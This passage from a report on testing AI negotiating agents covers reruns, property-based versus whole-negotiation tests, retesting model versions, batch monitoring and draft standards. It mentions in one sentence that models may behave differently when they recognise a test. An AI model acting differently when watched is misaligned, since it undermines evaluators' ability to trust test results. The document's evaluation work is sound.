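A tester who finds a breach will normally change the prompt and rerun the test. If the agent then passes the same 100 runs, the 3% bound does not apply, because the tester chose the new prompt to pass them. A fair test of the new prompt needs fresh set-ups.

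### Separate properties or whole negotiations

Cecilia Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that experiments with toy games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, predict little about how advanced agents will behave in the real world. The games are too simple to resemble real dealings. In more complex games, it is hard to tell whether an agent that failed to cooperate was unwilling or just reasoned badly. Current models also respond to details of framing that don't change the structure of the game. And if a model cooperates only because it pursues its goals badly, a more capable model may not cooperate.

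Tilli proposes measuring separate properties of agents instead. Researchers would learn how a property affects the outcomes of interactions, then measure how strongly a particular agent has it. She cites a finding that agents managed a shared resource more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Her list, which grew out of a 2025 workshop, has five groups of properties. The table shows three that matter to a negotiator, with a possible test of each for a seller's agent.

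| Property | What it means | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent responds in the same way to the same strategic situation | Change the greeting or currency and compare prices |
| Credibility | The agent can make others believe true claims, for example by giving up options | Give it a true limit of 85 and a way to prove it, and see whether it does so |
| Exploitability | Others can easily take advantage of the agent | Let a buyer's agent practise against it and measure how far the price falls |

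This approach lets a tester measure one property with many tasks, so a single oddly framed task affects the result less. It can also help show whether an agent is unwilling to do something or unable to do it.

However, an agent's properties affect each other. An agent that always comes down by 5 after calling an offer its last is easier to exploit because it is consistent. High scores on individual properties also don't guarantee good results. In Davidson and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 was among the best at keeping its offers in line with its private notes, yet it reached a deal with a copy of itself in only 28% of games. In TERMS-Bench, Grok 4.20 estimated its counterpart's hidden characteristics most accurately but ranked ninth for surplus. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probabilities for those characteristics closed only 1% of the gap between its results and the best achievable ones.

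Testers therefore need whole negotiations to check a forecast based on separate properties. Davidson and colleagues also point out that testers can keep generating new negotiations, so a model is less likely to have seen them in training. Tilli accepts that whole scenarios can confirm whether agents behave as predicted, but she objects to using them as the main basis for judging an agent.

A tester could combine the two methods by writing down a forecast before running full negotiations. Suppose the tester predicts from the separate scores that a seller's agent will average 85 against hard-bargaining buyers, but it averages only 72 in 200 full negotiations. Then one of the measures is wrong, or the tester has overlooked something. If the forecasts are accurate for several unfamiliar kinds of buyer, the tester has more reason to trust the forecast for the next kind. Models may behave differently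 when they recognise a test, which weakens forecasts from either method.

### Testing again and monitoring

A test result applies only to the version tested. In TERMS-Bench, GPT-5.5 got a larger share of the surplus than GPT-5.4 (0.61 against 0.53), but Claude Opus 4.7 got slightly less than Opus 4.6 (0.66 against 0.69). A seller who switched to the newer Claude model without testing it might have expected an improvement.

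Re-testing takes fewer negotiations if both versions face the same set-ups. Estimating a difference in price to within 1 took about 1,075 negotiations per version when the standard deviation was 11.8. If the two versions' prices in matching negotiations correlate at 0.8, about 215 per version are enough, because most of the variation comes from the set-ups and cancels out when the prices are compared.

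Monitoring an agent in use adds evidence from real counterparts and stakes. Salinas and colleagues call for audits when firms deploy a model, not only when developers build it. A seller could also check the average price of each batch of 100 sales. If prices normally average 80 with a standard deviation of 11.8, the batch average should rarely fall below 77.60, and the seller could investigate when it does. About one batch in 44 would raise a false alarm. If the true average fell to 75, the seller would almost certainly detect the drop after the next full batch, but would have lost about 500 by then.

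Rerunning the original test can help show whether the agent or its buyers have changed, which prices in real sales can't show on their own. If prices fall in real sales but not in the test, the buyers have probably changed. If they fall in both, the agent probably has.

### Standards and certificates

As of October 2026, there appears to be no recognised standard or certificate for how a negotiating agent bargains. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February. At the launch, it was asking for comments on agents' security, identity and authorisation, and planned to hold listening sessions from April (NIST, 2026).

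The American Arbitration Association's *AAA and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026) announced an open standard backed by Google, IBM and others. The standard lets agents find and verify a transaction's legal terms, the parties' consent and the procedure for resolving disputes. It could make the consequences of a deal more predictable, but it doesn't test how an agent reaches one.

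*ACTS*, a draft standard from Trustmybot.ai, proposes to certify the behaviour of agents that make commercial transactions, so that counterparties can check whether an agent stays within its authority. But Trustmybot.ai self-published the draft, and a claim to meet it does not show that an independent body has tested the agent.

A useful certificate would list the model version, the scaffold, the kinds of counterpart in the test and the number of runs, and it would no longer be valid once the agent was updated. A seller might gladly show buyers a certificate that its agent keeps its promises, but it would have good reason to keep the price results private, because buyers could use them to work out how to bargain with the agent.
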